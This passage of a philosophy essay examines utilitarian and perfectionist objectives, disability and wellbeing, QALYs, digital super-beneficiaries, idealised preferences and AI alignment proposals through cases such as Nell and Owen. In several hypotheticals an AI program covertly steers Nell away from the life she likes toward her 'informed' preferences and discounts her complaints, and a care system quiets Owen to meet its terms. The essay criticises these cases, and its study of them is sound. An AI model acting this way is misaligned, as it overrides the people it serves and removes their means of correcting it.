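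A perfectionist who maximised total achievement might not only deny lessons to people with little potential but also sacrifice them to people with more, for example by making the beginner work unpaid so that the pianist could practise. Some perfectionists rule this out by requiring that the pursuit of excellence respect each person's achievements, or their capacity for them. This constraint can come from the ideal itself, because an excellent life includes friendship and community, which require treating others with respect. The constraint clearly forbids the unpaid work, but it entitles the beginner to lessons only if passing someone over is disrespectful, and a defender of the pianist would say that it isn't.

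Perfectionists who recognise several kinds of excellence can avoid some of the ranking. Ana's carpentry might be as valuable as her classmates' mathematics, or impossible to compare with it. But a maximiser needs one number for each outcome, so if two goods are incomparable, the designers have to invent an exchange rate between them. That rate will rank people even though the ideal doesn't.

### Two people and 100 units of income

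The same conflict arises when the ideal is wellbeing, which requires no special talent. Sen argued in a 1973 book, and again in his 1979 lecture, that the utilitarian aim of maximising total wellbeing can give disabled people less than their fair share.

Let two people, A and B, share 100 units of income. A gets $\sqrt{x}$ units of wellbeing from $x$ units of income, and B, who is disabled, gets $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}$. Her conversion rate, the wellbeing she gains from a given amount of income, is half of his. The total is highest when the last unit of income does equal good in either place:

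$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{x_A}} = \frac{1}{4\sqrt{x_B}}$$

Total wellbeing is highest when A has four times as much income as B, so A gets 80 units and B gets 20. A's wellbeing is then 8.94 and B's is 2.24, a total of 11.18. With equal shares, A would have 7.07 and B 3.54, a total of 10.61. Compared with equal shares, the unequal division raises the total by about 5 per cent and lowers B's wellbeing by 37 per cent. B was already worse off than A at any given income, and now has less income too. Sen describes the disabled person in his version as "doubly worse off".

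Defenders of utilitarianism reply that it treats A and B alike, because a unit of wellbeing counts the same whoever has it. The economist John Harsanyi claimed that only utilitarianism avoids unfair discrimination between equally urgent needs. Sen answers that equal treatment can mean either that the last unit of income does equal good for each person or that both people end up equally well off. If everyone converted income into wellbeing at the same rate, an equal division would meet both standards, and utilitarians would choose it without aiming at equality. When people's rates differ, a division that meets the first standard may not meet the second, and Sen sees no reason to consider only the first.

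He is careful about how much he claims. People who are worse off do not always gain less from an extra unit, and the split depends on exactly how a disability affects wellbeing. The following formulas all describe a disabled person who is worse off than A at any shared level of income above 20 units:

| A's wellbeing from $x$ units | B's wellbeing from $x$ units | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
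| $x$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}x$ | 100 | 0 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}$ | 80 | 20 |
| $\ln x$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln x$ | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | $\sqrt{x} - 3$ | 50 | 50 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | $\sqrt{x - 20}$ | 40 | 60 |

In the fourth row, B's disability makes her worse off by a fixed amount that income can't change, so it doesn't affect how a maximiser divides income. In the last row, she spends her first 20 units on care and equipment, which leaves her no better off than someone with nothing. After that she benefits from income as much as A does, and the maximiser pays her extra costs in full. But if those costs were 60 units instead of 20, the highest total the maximiser could reach while helping both would be 8.94. Giving everything to A produces 10, so B would get nothing.

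Sen's objection therefore applies to people who are worse off overall and also gain less from the next unit. A utilitarian could avoid it by rescaling B's wellbeing so that a small gain to her counts as a large one, but the numbers would then reflect a decision to favour her rather than how well off she is. In 1973 Sen had proposed an axiom under which disadvantage always takes priority, but by 1979 he considered it stronger than the argument needed. Giving any weight to how badly off B is overall already departs from maximising the total.

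### Utility monsters and digital minds

If B's conversion rate is $k$ times A's, and both still have square-root returns, her share of the income is

$$\frac{k^2}{1 + k^2}$$

At $k = \tfrac{1}{2}$ this gives the 20 per cent above, at $k = 10$ it gives 99 per cent, and at $k = 100$ it gives 99.99 per cent. The person who falls short is now A, an ordinary person whose only failing is that somebody else benefits more. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an extreme case of this, "utility monsters" that gain far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone else to them, which Nozick considered an embarrassment for the theory.

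Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that engineers could build such beings. They assume that suitably designed software could be conscious and have interests of its own. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a mind that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. Such a mind might run thousands of times faster than a brain, and so experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Its designers could leave out the boredom and habituation that limit human pleasure. If wellbeing consists of satisfied preferences, they could give it preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

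The ability to copy digital minds affects the arithmetic most. Each extra unit of income benefits a single person less than the one before, which is why A kept a little even at $k = 100$. A population of digital minds can avoid this by spending extra income on new copies, who benefit as much as the earlier ones did. Suppose each unit of income spent on copies produces 10 units of wellbeing, however many copies already exist. The maximiser will then stop giving income to A after 0.0025 units. If A needs 1 unit of income to survive, the maximiser will give him nothing, because that unit would produce 1 unit of wellbeing for him and 10 for the copies. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a simple utilitarian would transfer everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful.

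They also argue that the problem remains even if we reject utilitarianism. If a state pays everyone a basic income, and digital minds have an equal claim to it and multiply quickly, an equal payment could fall below what a human needs to live. Paying for equal benefits would be worse for humans, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a forum post written for Arb Research, replies that states already pay disability benefits and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. A state could likewise pay humans more because they need more. This answers the charge of unfairness well, and it reverses Sen's example by giving the inefficient person more. It doesn't solve the problem of numbers, because every new copy still adds a claim. Shulman and Bostrom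 suggest limits on reproduction to deal with that problem. They point out that human societies would probably also restrict reproduction if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste.

The post also questions whether super-beneficiaries are possible in some of the ways proposed. A large population of digital minds might produce most of the world's wellbeing without any one of them being especially efficient. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever, which would be a poor life if a good one needs a balance of different goods. It is also hard to say what would make one mind's pleasure more intense than another's. In reply to this last point, a commenter imagined engineers copying a human brain digitally and altering it step by step to intensify its experiences, so that each version could be compared with the one before. These objections weaken the case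 for particular kinds of super-beneficiary, but the case for faster minds and for copies that need fewer resources doesn't depend on more intense pleasure.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. To a utilitarian, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest it might be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything themselves, because a digital economy would be so much richer than the present one. According to the forum post, they don't explain the second figure, which presumably relies on people gaining little from wealth beyond a certain point.

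The compromise would appeal to people who are unsure which moral theory is right, or who want to avoid a conflict. A system that only maximised total wellbeing would still take the last 0.01 per cent, for the same reason that the tutoring program gave Ana no hours even when she learned almost as fast as her classmates. Something other than the objective would have to protect the human share. Shulman and Bostrom consider this the harder part of the problem, and suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They acknowledge that designing minds to consent may be objectionable.

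### Replacing people

A maximiser that can create people can replace those who score low instead of moving resources between people. Giving extra weight to the worst off doesn't prevent this. For example, if the value of a life is the square root of its wellbeing, replacing a person whose wellbeing is 25 with one whose wellbeing is 36 still raises that person's contribution to the total from 5 to 6.

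Some philosophers block the argument by denying that creating a happy person makes the world better. Jan Narveson's slogan was that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version of this view, the newcomer's happiness is no reason to create her, but the loss to the person she replaces counts fully. Shulman and Bostrom object that the strict version would also give people no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. According to the forum post on their paper, this objection is weaker than they suppose, because someone can believe that adding happy people is neutral without believing that an act is good only if it makes a particular person better off.

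A more moderate view gives extra weight to the wellbeing of people who already exist, which makes replacing them harder to justify but doesn't rule it out. If an existing person's wellbeing counts three times as much as a newcomer's, replacement still raises the weighted total whenever the newcomer would have more than three times as much wellbeing.

A right not to be killed would protect existing people more securely, but it wouldn't affect decisions about who comes into existence, such as which embryo to implant. The philosopher Amanda Askell, who describes herself as quite utilitarian, discusses these decisions in *Utilitarians and disability activists* (2017). She accepts that utilitarians would, other things being equal, rather create a person without a harmful condition than a person with one. But she adds that the reason for this preference can be very weak. Utilitarians would also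 prefer to create someone with a 9 per cent chance of a headache on her 32nd birthday than someone with a 10 per cent chance, and almost any other consideration could outweigh that preference.

Digital minds, even super-beneficiaries, would also face replacement when they fell short of their successors. Software is easy to copy, so the owner of a computer could delete an older mind and immediately run the newest edition on the same machine. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to encourage this, which would produce large numbers of very short lives.

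### Does disability lower wellbeing?

Sen stipulated that his disabled person was worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) traces how philosophers came to question whether this is generally true. The traditional view is that disability harms people even apart from ableism, meaning the discrimination and barriers that disabled people face. Elizabeth Barnes rejects this view for physical disabilities. She argues that, without ableism, a physical disability would be a "mere difference", comparable to sex or sexual orientation, and could make a life better or worse depending on what accompanied it.

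Her critics argue that a disability removes options. Her defenders reply that most people have more ways of living well than they can use. Someone who can't hear symphonies may get as much from sunsets, and a blind person can have a rich life without developing exceptional hearing. Even so, a person with fewer ways to attain a good has fewer alternatives if one is lost, so disability might make wellbeing less secure without lowering it.

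Jeff McMahan, another critic of the view that disabilities are neutral, argues that if each one were neutral, having all of them at once would be neutral too, which he thinks nobody can believe. His argument assumes that the effects of disabilities more or less add up, but they may not. A blind person can still enjoy music and a deaf person can still enjoy painting, but someone who is both blind and deaf has neither sense to make up for the loss of the other.

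Most people think it is wrong to make someone disabled but fine to cure them, which would be odd if disability were neutral. Barnes explains the difference without treating disability as bad: causing a disability interferes with a person without her consent, she may dislike the result, and adapting to any major change is hard. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu reply that causing disability still seems wrong in cases where none of this applies. Barnes suspects that it seems wrong in those cases only to people who already believe disability is bad.

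Surveys support neither a tragic view of disability nor a completely neutral one. Most disabled people report a high quality of life, much higher than non-disabled people expect. But a 2023 review by Avram Hiller found that in most studies disabled people rate their wellbeing somewhat lower than others do, and people with certain disabilities rate theirs much lower. Hiller also concluded that ableism doesn't explain the whole difference.

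Some philosophers discount the high ratings as the result of adaptation, which they compare to Aesop's fox deciding that the grapes he can't reach must be sour. The comparison fits better when a newly disabled person lowers her goals, which raises her satisfaction without changing much else, than when she learns new skills. Barnes points out that critics can't dismiss disabled people's testimony merely because it conflicts with the belief that disability is bad, since the testimony is supposed to test that belief. Much of the testimony also describes what people do rather than how satisfied they feel. Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed, wrote that she ran a psychotherapy practice, made and exhibited art, and took her blender out to dinner with friends.

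An ideal can also exclude some people from living well by definition. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum once included the use of all five senses in a list of capabilities that every flourishing life requires. By that standard, no blind or deaf person could flourish, however well their life went. Since about 2000, Nussbaum has required only that people be able to use "the senses", which any combination of senses can satisfy. Many more people now meet the standard without any change in their lives.

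According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers who seem to disagree about disability agree that its effects vary too much for a simple generalisation. If a condition were good for 40 per cent of the people who had it, bad for 40 per cent and neutral for the rest, its average effect might be zero, but "neutral" would describe only a fifth of them. The entry concludes that most disabilities probably have effects that vary widely and are somewhat negative on average in the world as it is.

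This evidence doesn't show how a utilitarian would divide income between A and B. Surveys measure how well off people are, but the division depends on how much each would gain from more income. Someone who rates her life at 6 out of 10 may gain enormously from an inexpensive wheelchair, while someone at 9 may gain almost nothing from the same money. A finding that disabled people are on average slightly worse off is therefore compatible with every row of the table, including the one in which B gets more than A. To work out the division, researchers would have to measure how much particular kinds of help benefit particular people.

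### Real and apparent disagreements

Askell sorts five common objections to utilitarianism from disability activists into misunderstandings and real disputes. She thinks it is a misunderstanding that utilitarians must consider all disabilities bad. Utilitarians object to whatever lowers wellbeing, and some disabilities may not lower it, or may bring benefits that compensate, such as membership of a close deaf community. She also rejects the claim that utilitarians support euthanising disabled people. Many utilitarians defend voluntary euthanasia in extreme cases, whether or not the person is disabled. She thinks utilitarians are probably divided about harder cases in which the person can't consent, such as a baby in agony who will soon die.

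The dispute over whether utilitarians want to eliminate disabilities is partly real. Askell imagines Tom, who has been blind from birth and is somewhat worse off for it. Surgery to give him sight would cost $100, and assistance that made him just as happy without it would cost $200. Tom has no preference between them. A utilitarian will choose surgery unless the variety that one more blind person adds to society is worth at least $100. Askell expects disability activists to value that variety more highly on average, because they may see it as good in itself, whereas a utilitarian values it only for what it does for people.

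One objection to utilitarianism is that utilitarians consider disabled people's lives less valuable. Askell replies that "less valuable" is ambiguous. A harmful condition reduces the wellbeing in a life, as a stubbed toe does, but utilitarians still count each person's wellbeing equally. She adds that utilitarianism doesn't entitle people with more wellbeing to more resources, and that utilitarians usually want to help those who have less.

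Askell is right that a high level of wellbeing gives nobody a greater claim. But Sen's example depends on how much people gain from a given amount of money. Utilitarians usually help the worst off because the worst off usually gain more. When they gain less, as B does, a utilitarian would give the money to others. Askell's own comparison of treatments shows how strong this effect can be. If surgery did half as much good per person as assistance, but the same budget could pay for surgery for 1,000 people or assistance for 3, she says that surgery would do more good overall.

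### Quality-adjusted life years

Health systems already use an objective of this kind. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a weight for the person's health, where 1 means full health and 0 means a state no better than death. Health economists use QALYs to compare the health benefits of treatments relative to their cost. To set the weights, they may ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a given condition (a time trade-off) or what risk of death they would accept for a cure (a standard gamble). If people consider eight years in full health as good as ten years of using a wheelchair, the weight is 0.8.

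Suppose two patients need the same life-saving operation, and each would live ten years after it. One uses a wheelchair and would still need it after the operation. Saving her produces 8 QALYs and saving the other patient produces 10, so a hospital that could afford only one operation and aimed to maximise QALYs would let the wheelchair user die. She would lose just as many years as the other patient, and may value them just as much.

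Some of this harm may come from bad measurement. Doctors and members of the public often rate life with a disability far lower than disabled people do. Time trade-offs and standard gambles also give variable and unreliable results. If the correct weight were 0.95, the gap would shrink to half a QALY, but the hospital would still save the other patient.

Setting the weight for using a wheelchair at 1, the same as full health, would allow disabled people to be saved on equal terms, but preventing paralysis would then count as no benefit. On this measure, the health system would have no reason to pay for treatments that many disabled people want.

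One proposal is to supplement QALYs with a measure that counts every year of life equally, whatever its quality. By that measure, both patients would gain ten years. A treatment that improves health without extending life could still be credited through the ordinary QALY calculation. The proposal doesn't help people whose condition shortens their lives. If the wheelchair user could expect to live only five years after the operation, the hospital would again prefer the other patient.

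The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates proposals of this kind to before the Covid-19 pandemic, which gave them more force. QALYs can be used to decide whether a drug is worth its price for everyone who might need it. When hospitals faced the prospect of running short of ventilators, the same calculation could have decided which of two identifiable people lived. Comparing treatments is easier to defend than choosing between patients, since a limited budget makes some comparison unavoidable and the alternative may be a decision nobody can inspect. But it can still disadvantage a group if the drug treats a condition found mainly among people whose years receive a low weight.

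Other philosophers doubt that public policy should aim at overall wellbeing. They argue that justice requires opportunities, access and freedom from domination, regardless of how happy these make someone. A wheelchair user's claim to enter a public library would then rest on her being a member of the public, even if she enjoys books less than other readers do.

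## Replacing what people want with what they would ideally want

One way to avoid ranking people's lives is to give people what they want. But some of what they want is mistaken, so many theorists would instead satisfy their idealised preferences, meaning what they would want if they were rational and informed.

Nell delivers the post in a small town. She plays cards with her sister, sings in a mediocre choir, and is content. She also refuses to take her blood-pressure tablets because she wrongly believes they cause memory loss. A fully informed Nell would want to take them. She would also know exactly what a life spent studying the deep sea would have been like, and would find her post round contemptible by comparison. A program that served the informed Nell might save the actual Nell from a stroke and then start dismantling the life she likes.

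### Why theorists idealise preferences

The tablets are the easy case. Nell wants to stay healthy and is wrong about how to do it, so correcting her belief helps her get what she already wants.

Addiction is a harder case than wants based on false beliefs, because an addict may have no false beliefs to correct. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. Theorists usually side with the second desire, but it isn't obvious why a desire about another desire should have more authority.

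Sen's point about people who reconcile themselves to having little may also apply to Nell, who left school at 16, as girls from her street always did. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that people whose preferences adapt to an oppressive environment do not become better informed or more rational. That is a reason to distrust the adapted preferences, but giving Nell more facts may not bring back any wishes she has lost. It is also hard to tell from outside whether she has adapted to a narrow life or simply likes it.

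### Three procedures

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton described an ideal advisor, a version of a person who has full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and makes no errors in reasoning about how to reach her ends. His procedure outputs whatever this advisor would want her actual self to want. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. An informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

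Harsanyi's 1977 procedure uses everyone's preferences to rank outcomes for society. It first replaces each person's preferences with those she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for choosing. It then discards preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, and combines the rest. Suppose ten neighbours would each gain 1 unit from seeing Nell humiliated, and she would lose 6. An ordinary sum favours humiliating her by 4 units. Harsanyi's procedure removes the neighbours' 10 units, which leaves only her loss. The procedure has no similar step for removing any contempt that a better-informed Nell would have for her actual self.

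In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a procedure for deriving the goals of a very powerful AI system from what humanity as a whole would want. According to the entry on the proposal at LessWrong, a forum that grew up around his writing, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would repeat the prediction across humanity, find the wishes that converge, and use them to generate its utility function. The entry illustrates the prediction for one person with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for the wrong box, but would ask for the other if he knew where the diamond was.

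Yudkowsky suggested that convergence might favour a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of people over a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent, so it isn't a majority vote. He also wrote, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and tried to do things on his behalf.

### Nell and her informed self

The two Nells might rate two possible lives as follows, out of 10:

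| | Nell's rating while living it | Informed Nell's rating for herself |
|---|---|---|
| Post round, sister and choir | 8 | 2 |
| Retraining in marine biology | 4 | 9 |

A program that maximises the right-hand column will steer Nell towards marine biology. It can do this without force, by filling her evenings with courses, no longer reminding her about choir practice and recommending flats near a university. If she moves, the objective rises from 2 to 9 while her own rating falls from 8 to 4.

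Complaining won't help her much. A program that served her actual preferences would have to treat a complaint as a reason to change course. Under this objective, a complaint matters only as evidence about what the informed Nell would want, and everyone already knows that the actual Nell disagrees with her. Idealising Nell's preferences therefore takes away her most direct way of stopping the program.

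Some of the harm might come from bad measurement. Nobody can interview the informed Nell, so the program has to predict what she would want, and designers who value careers more than choirs may build their own taste into the prediction. But the table assumes the prediction is correct. If the informed Nell really would despise the post round, better data won't prevent the harm, because it will only make the program more confident in a prediction that was already right.

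The program could also educate Nell until she agreed with her informed self, much as the news app gave its reader a taste for conspiracy theories. She might end up glad of it. The theory was supposed to settle, among other things, whether that would make up for what she lost.

### Is there one informed Nell?

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that no single person could take in everything an ideal advisor has to know. For example, feeling the full appeal of a quiet life requires a temperament that prevents a person from feeling the full appeal of an explorer's life. To appreciate both, they would have to change so much that they would have little reason to accept the resulting person's verdict as their own.

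David Sobel had asked a year earlier how the informed self would acquire her knowledge. Reading about a life isn't enough to know what it is like to live it. If she lives through the possible lives one after another, each affects how she experiences the next. Someone who has already sung in great opera houses can't find out what the town choir is like for a person who has never sung anywhere else. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but she might not then react to them in one settled way.

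David Enoch objected in 2005 that theorists have no good reason to idealise. We trust someone with a working clock to tell us the time because her beliefs track the actual time. An ideal advisor theorist can't defend full information this way, because on that theory there is no independent fact about Nell's good for the advisor to track. If there were, that fact would settle what is good for Nell, and the advisor would be unnecessary. Sobel later replied that a preference is a preference for something, and a person needs information to know what that thing is really like. This seems right, but it only justifies telling Nell what marine biology involves, not adding ambition, empathy or a love of consistency to her character.

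The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has treated a theory of this kind as his best guess about value, but argues that it can't provide a single authoritative answer. He considers three ways to choose the idealisation.

One way to specify what a person would ideally want is to do it without consulting their own attitudes, for example by requiring full information. But a being that knew everything would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy, and the person it came from might be unable to understand its wishes. More facts also wouldn't settle conflicts between values. If Nell can't work out from what she knows now how to weigh discovery against her sister's company, she may not be able to if she knows everything else either.

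Another option is to use whatever method of reflection Nell actually endorses. Most people have never chosen one, and if asked, their answers might depend on the weather or on what they had just read. Even if Nell did have a method, the theory would imply that she could not be wrong about it. But she might find that it led her to give up something she cherished, and reasonably conclude that the method was at fault.

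The remaining option is to use the method her idealised self would endorse, which is circular. It is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to choose one using the best voting system. We could accept any method that the resulting idealised self approves of, but many bad methods would pass that test. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. They regard it as a revelation afterwards, but an altruist deciding whether to read it learns nothing from their approval.

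He still thinks idealisation can be useful. Different informed versions of a person may agree on a lot, and hardly any version of Nell would want her to risk a stroke over a false belief. Where they disagree, he suggests treating them as possible advisers and letting the actual person decide which to listen to. Someone who is unsure what she values has much to gain from consulting them, but Nell is sure of her values, so she also has something to lose. If a program consults them for her, its designers have to choose the idealisation, and they can't justify that choice by appealing to what she would ideally want.

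### Advising the person who exists

Defenders of ideal advisors can object that the table is based on the wrong question. Railton's procedure uses what the informed Nell would want for the actual Nell, who has never studied the deep sea and doesn't miss it, rather than the life she would want for herself. An informed Nell who cared about the actual Nell would compare the 8 with the 4 and recommend the post round, along with the tablets. People often give advice of this kind, as when a doctor who hates climbing tells a climber which boots to buy.

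Defenders of idealisation can add that leaving people in error also harms them. Suppose the tablets would cut Nell's risk of a stroke over ten years from 10 to 7 per cent. If a program deferred to 100 people like her without correcting their mistake, we would expect three more strokes over that period. Someone who objects to idealisation because it hurts people has to count those strokes too.

This reply is strong and removes most of the harm in Nell's case, but it depends on the advisor's goodwill, which full information doesn't guarantee. Sobel worried that an informed self might regard our ordinary condition as we would regard severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead. The theorist could stipulate that the advisor cares only about what is good for Nell, but that would be circular, because the advisor was meant to explain what is good for her.

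A more modest use of the idea is to give Nell the information and leave the decision to her. A program could explain that the tablets don't cause memory loss and show her the evidence. If she then started taking them, nobody would have needed to defer to an imaginary person. If she still refused, the program's designers would have to decide whether it could do anything more for her own good.

### Who may act on the ideal?

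Paternalism is acting against someone's wishes for her own good, and philosophers have discussed it mostly as a question about the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several versions of the principle of state neutrality, which many of Rawls's followers accept. One forbids the state from promoting the good unless the people under its authority consent. Another forbids it from aiming to promote the good unless society broadly agrees on what is good. A third forbids it from giving reasons that appeal to ideas of the good that reasonable people dispute.

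Under the third version, Nell's town council could justify subsidising evening courses in science by saying that they would help residents find work, but not by saying that studying is a better way to spend an evening than playing cards. The second and third versions both have gaps. If nearly everyone in a country shared a religion, the second would let the state promote it, which doesn't seem neutral. The third would let the state promote a religion for the sake of civil peace. Some defenders of neutrality have therefore combined these two versions, so that the state can't favour one permissible idea of the good even as a means to a neutral end.

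Perfectionists reject all these versions. Joseph Raz argues that valuable ways of life need political support, and that strict neutrality would endanger many cherished parts of a culture. Steven Wall argues that defenders of neutrality overvalue agreement compared with other goods. Raz also argues that autonomy matters because it lets people choose among good options, so a government that removes a worthless one may take nothing of value from them. He would allow coercion to prevent people from harming themselves as well as others.

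This needn't threaten the post round. Raz thinks there are many good but incompatible ways to live, and Wall describes a limited form of neutrality that a perfectionist could accept: when reason can't rank two ideals that people in a society hold, a state that promotes the good should support both even-handedly. This rule protects Nell if officials recognise her life as one of the good ones, but not if they think reason ranks marine biology higher.

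A perfectionist government can also use subsidies instead of coercion. Jeremy Waldron objects that changing the costs of people's options to improve their choices is manipulative, and also insulting because it treats them as unable to judge for themselves. George Sher replies that every government affects what its citizens want, whether it means to or not, so doing it deliberately needn't reduce their autonomy further. This answers the charge of manipulation better than the charge of insult. Even if Nell doesn't mind cheap courses, she may mind that the council subsidises them because it thinks little of how she spends her evenings.

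Other critics accept the aim of improving people's lives but argue that pressuring them defeats it. On this view, an activity makes a person's life better only if she endorses its value, so pushing Nell into marine biology would do her no good. This requirement protects her while she disagrees, but it offers less protection against a system that can also change what she endorses.

### Respecting Nell or respecting her views

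Defenders of neutrality often say that it expresses respect for persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two ideas in this claim. According to the first, the state respects Nell by respecting her ability to think about how to live and to change her mind, so the council could argue publicly that studying is worthwhile if its reasons were good. According to the second, the state must also respect the views she has reached, even mistaken ones, as long as she reached them reasonably and they are part of who she is. Martha Nussbaum defends something like the second idea. She argues that people's doctrines are so deeply involved in their search for meaning that a government that disparages those doctrines suggests the people themselves are worth less.

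The second idea protects Nell's preference for the post round more than her preference about the tablets, because her attachment to a quiet life near her sister is part of who she is, while her belief about memory loss is a mistake she could drop and still be the same person.

How much it protects depends on what counts as reasonable. If a view qualifies only when its holder would keep it after learning more and reflecting critically, many people's ideas of the good life, perhaps including Nell's, will not qualify. If any sincere effort to find meaning is enough, nearly every view qualifies, including some that involve little reasoning. It is then unclear why respect for people's ability to reason should require the state to respect those views.

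### Terms that users write

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) address the same dispute over AI in *Positive Alignment*. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in their own names. They argue that AI safety work has concentrated on preventing harm, and that AI systems should also support human flourishing. They recognise that this could become paternalistic, and their main safeguard concerns who decides what flourishing is.

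The proposal distinguishes consented guidance, in which a user authorises a system to help bring her immediate actions into line with goals she holds on reflection, from technocratic imposition, in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. A user may also choose a system that simply follows instructions. Unlike coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal doesn't assume that people's ideas of flourishing lead to one coherent endpoint.

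This suits Nell well. She could tell her assistant to argue with her about the tablets but not to interfere with her evenings, and she could withdraw those instructions.

The way developers measure flourishing could still introduce an ideal. Because long-term studies are slow, Laukkonen and colleagues suggest short-term signs of flourishing, such as a shift from impulsive to reflective desires, or new skills that let a user do a task without help. Nell enjoys cards without reflecting on them and doesn't want to learn anything new, so she would show little progress on these measures. A developer who trained a system to improve her scores would be rewarding it for changing her. Laukkonen and colleagues warn against reducing flourishing to one quantity. They leave open whether, and when, a system may resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of her long-term good.

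Under the proposal, communities would write terms too. A local group or profession could write its own norms as a module that fits over a general model, and members who disagreed could leave or make an altered copy of the module. People who didn't want to write their own terms could buy a ready-made package.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the standards of its social role, as a self-driving car follows the rules of the road, rather than target its user's preferences, actual or idealised. They accept that a system can sometimes work out what someone would want if she knew more. But people's values also change through drift, deliberate choice or transforming experiences, and then neither the earlier nor the later self is necessarily more rational.

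A general assistant should act as a good assistant would. A good assistant stays uncertain about what the user values, and doesn't assume that she wants the same things in different settings. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best or trying to optimise her life. It lets her values change without manipulating them. It may try to dissuade someone who wants to do harm in anger, and may refuse to harm others itself.

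Under this proposal, the ideal applies to the assistant's conduct, so the assistant, rather than the person, can fall short of it. Nobody has to compare the post round with marine biology. The drawback is that an assistant that only informs people will sometimes fail to prevent serious mistakes. If Nell hears the evidence and still refuses the tablets, her risk of a stroke stays at 10 per cent.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. They favour a demanding test of fairness, under which the standards must be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Where people haven't agreed, a system could follow the standards they would have agreed to. This avoids much of the negotiation, but it brings idealisation back, because someone must predict what suitably placed, rational versions of those people would accept.

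### People who cannot write or negotiate terms

Owen is 30 and has a profound intellectual disability. He doesn't speak, and he lives in a care home where an AI system controls the lights and music in his room and alerts staff when he seems to need them. He can't authorise the system to promote his flourishing, so someone else has to write the terms. If the home writes them and is short of staff, it may define flourishing as being calm, and the system could then meet the terms by keeping Owen quiet.

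Asking what Owen would ideally want doesn't solve this. An Owen with full information and perfect reasoning would have so little in common with the real Owen that his advice would be like a stranger's. The two ideas of respect don't help much either, since both concern people's ability to respond to reasons.

A role standard works better here, because a good carer doesn't need instructions from Owen. The standard could require the system to learn what he reaches for and turns away from, and to fetch someone when he is distressed instead of trying to quiet him. The United Nations committee on the rights of disabled people took a similar approach in 2014. It said that when nobody can establish what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of his will and preferences, not on what they judge to be in his best interests.

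The standards for an assistant who helps people make informed choices would fit Owen badly, however, so the negotiators would have to consider users like him. He can't reject their proposals himself. T. M. Scanlon, the philosopher who proposed the test of reasonable rejection, discusses trustees who object on behalf of those who can't. A trustee from outside the home would give Owen some protection, but only as far as the trustee understood him.

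Adults can't always follow a child's stated wishes, so some idealisation is unavoidable, as when a parent makes a six-year-old brush his teeth. One of Laukkonen and colleagues' examples is a parent who buys a homeschooling package for an AI model from an educational charity. The parent chooses the terms and can cancel them, but the child grows up under them. If the child approves of the package at 18, that will be weak evidence that it was good for him, because the package helped form the values he judges it by. Like the readers of Carlsmith's novel, he might also have approved of the opposite package.

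A tutor's role could set limits that apply no matter who is paying. For example, the standard could require an AI tutor to teach a child about ways of life other than his parents', so that he could later choose between them. Some parents would call this an imposition. The child's future interests conflict with the parents' authority here, and letting the user write the standard settles the conflict in favour of whoever holds the account.

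Adults in a small minority can write their own terms, but the cost per person may be high. If a module for a minority language and its customs costs $60,000 to build and test, a community of 300 would pay $200 per person, while a community of a million would pay 6 cents each. Laukkonen and colleagues hope that a competitive market will lower such barriers, but they also warn that AI models will tend to serve the preferences that are easiest to read or have the most money behind them. The right to leave is also less useful in a small community, because a member who rejects her elders' module may have no alternative except a general model that handles her language poorly.

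Negotiation has a similar weakness if it rests on mutual benefit, because 300 people have little to withhold from a large developer. The test of reasonable rejection protects them better, since a serious objection counts however few people share it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest giving more say to those whom a system could hurt most, such as by choosing them to judge which outputs are harmful. When the judges disagree sharply, the developer might give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. A small group could then block a harmful rule, but one unreasonable person could also block a good one. And a group missing from the developer's records, as Rosa was from the care agency's, would have no judges at all.

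## Applying an ideal under imperfect conditions

An ideal for a whole society usually sets several conditions at once. Real governments can meet only some of them, and meeting one more may leave people worse off.

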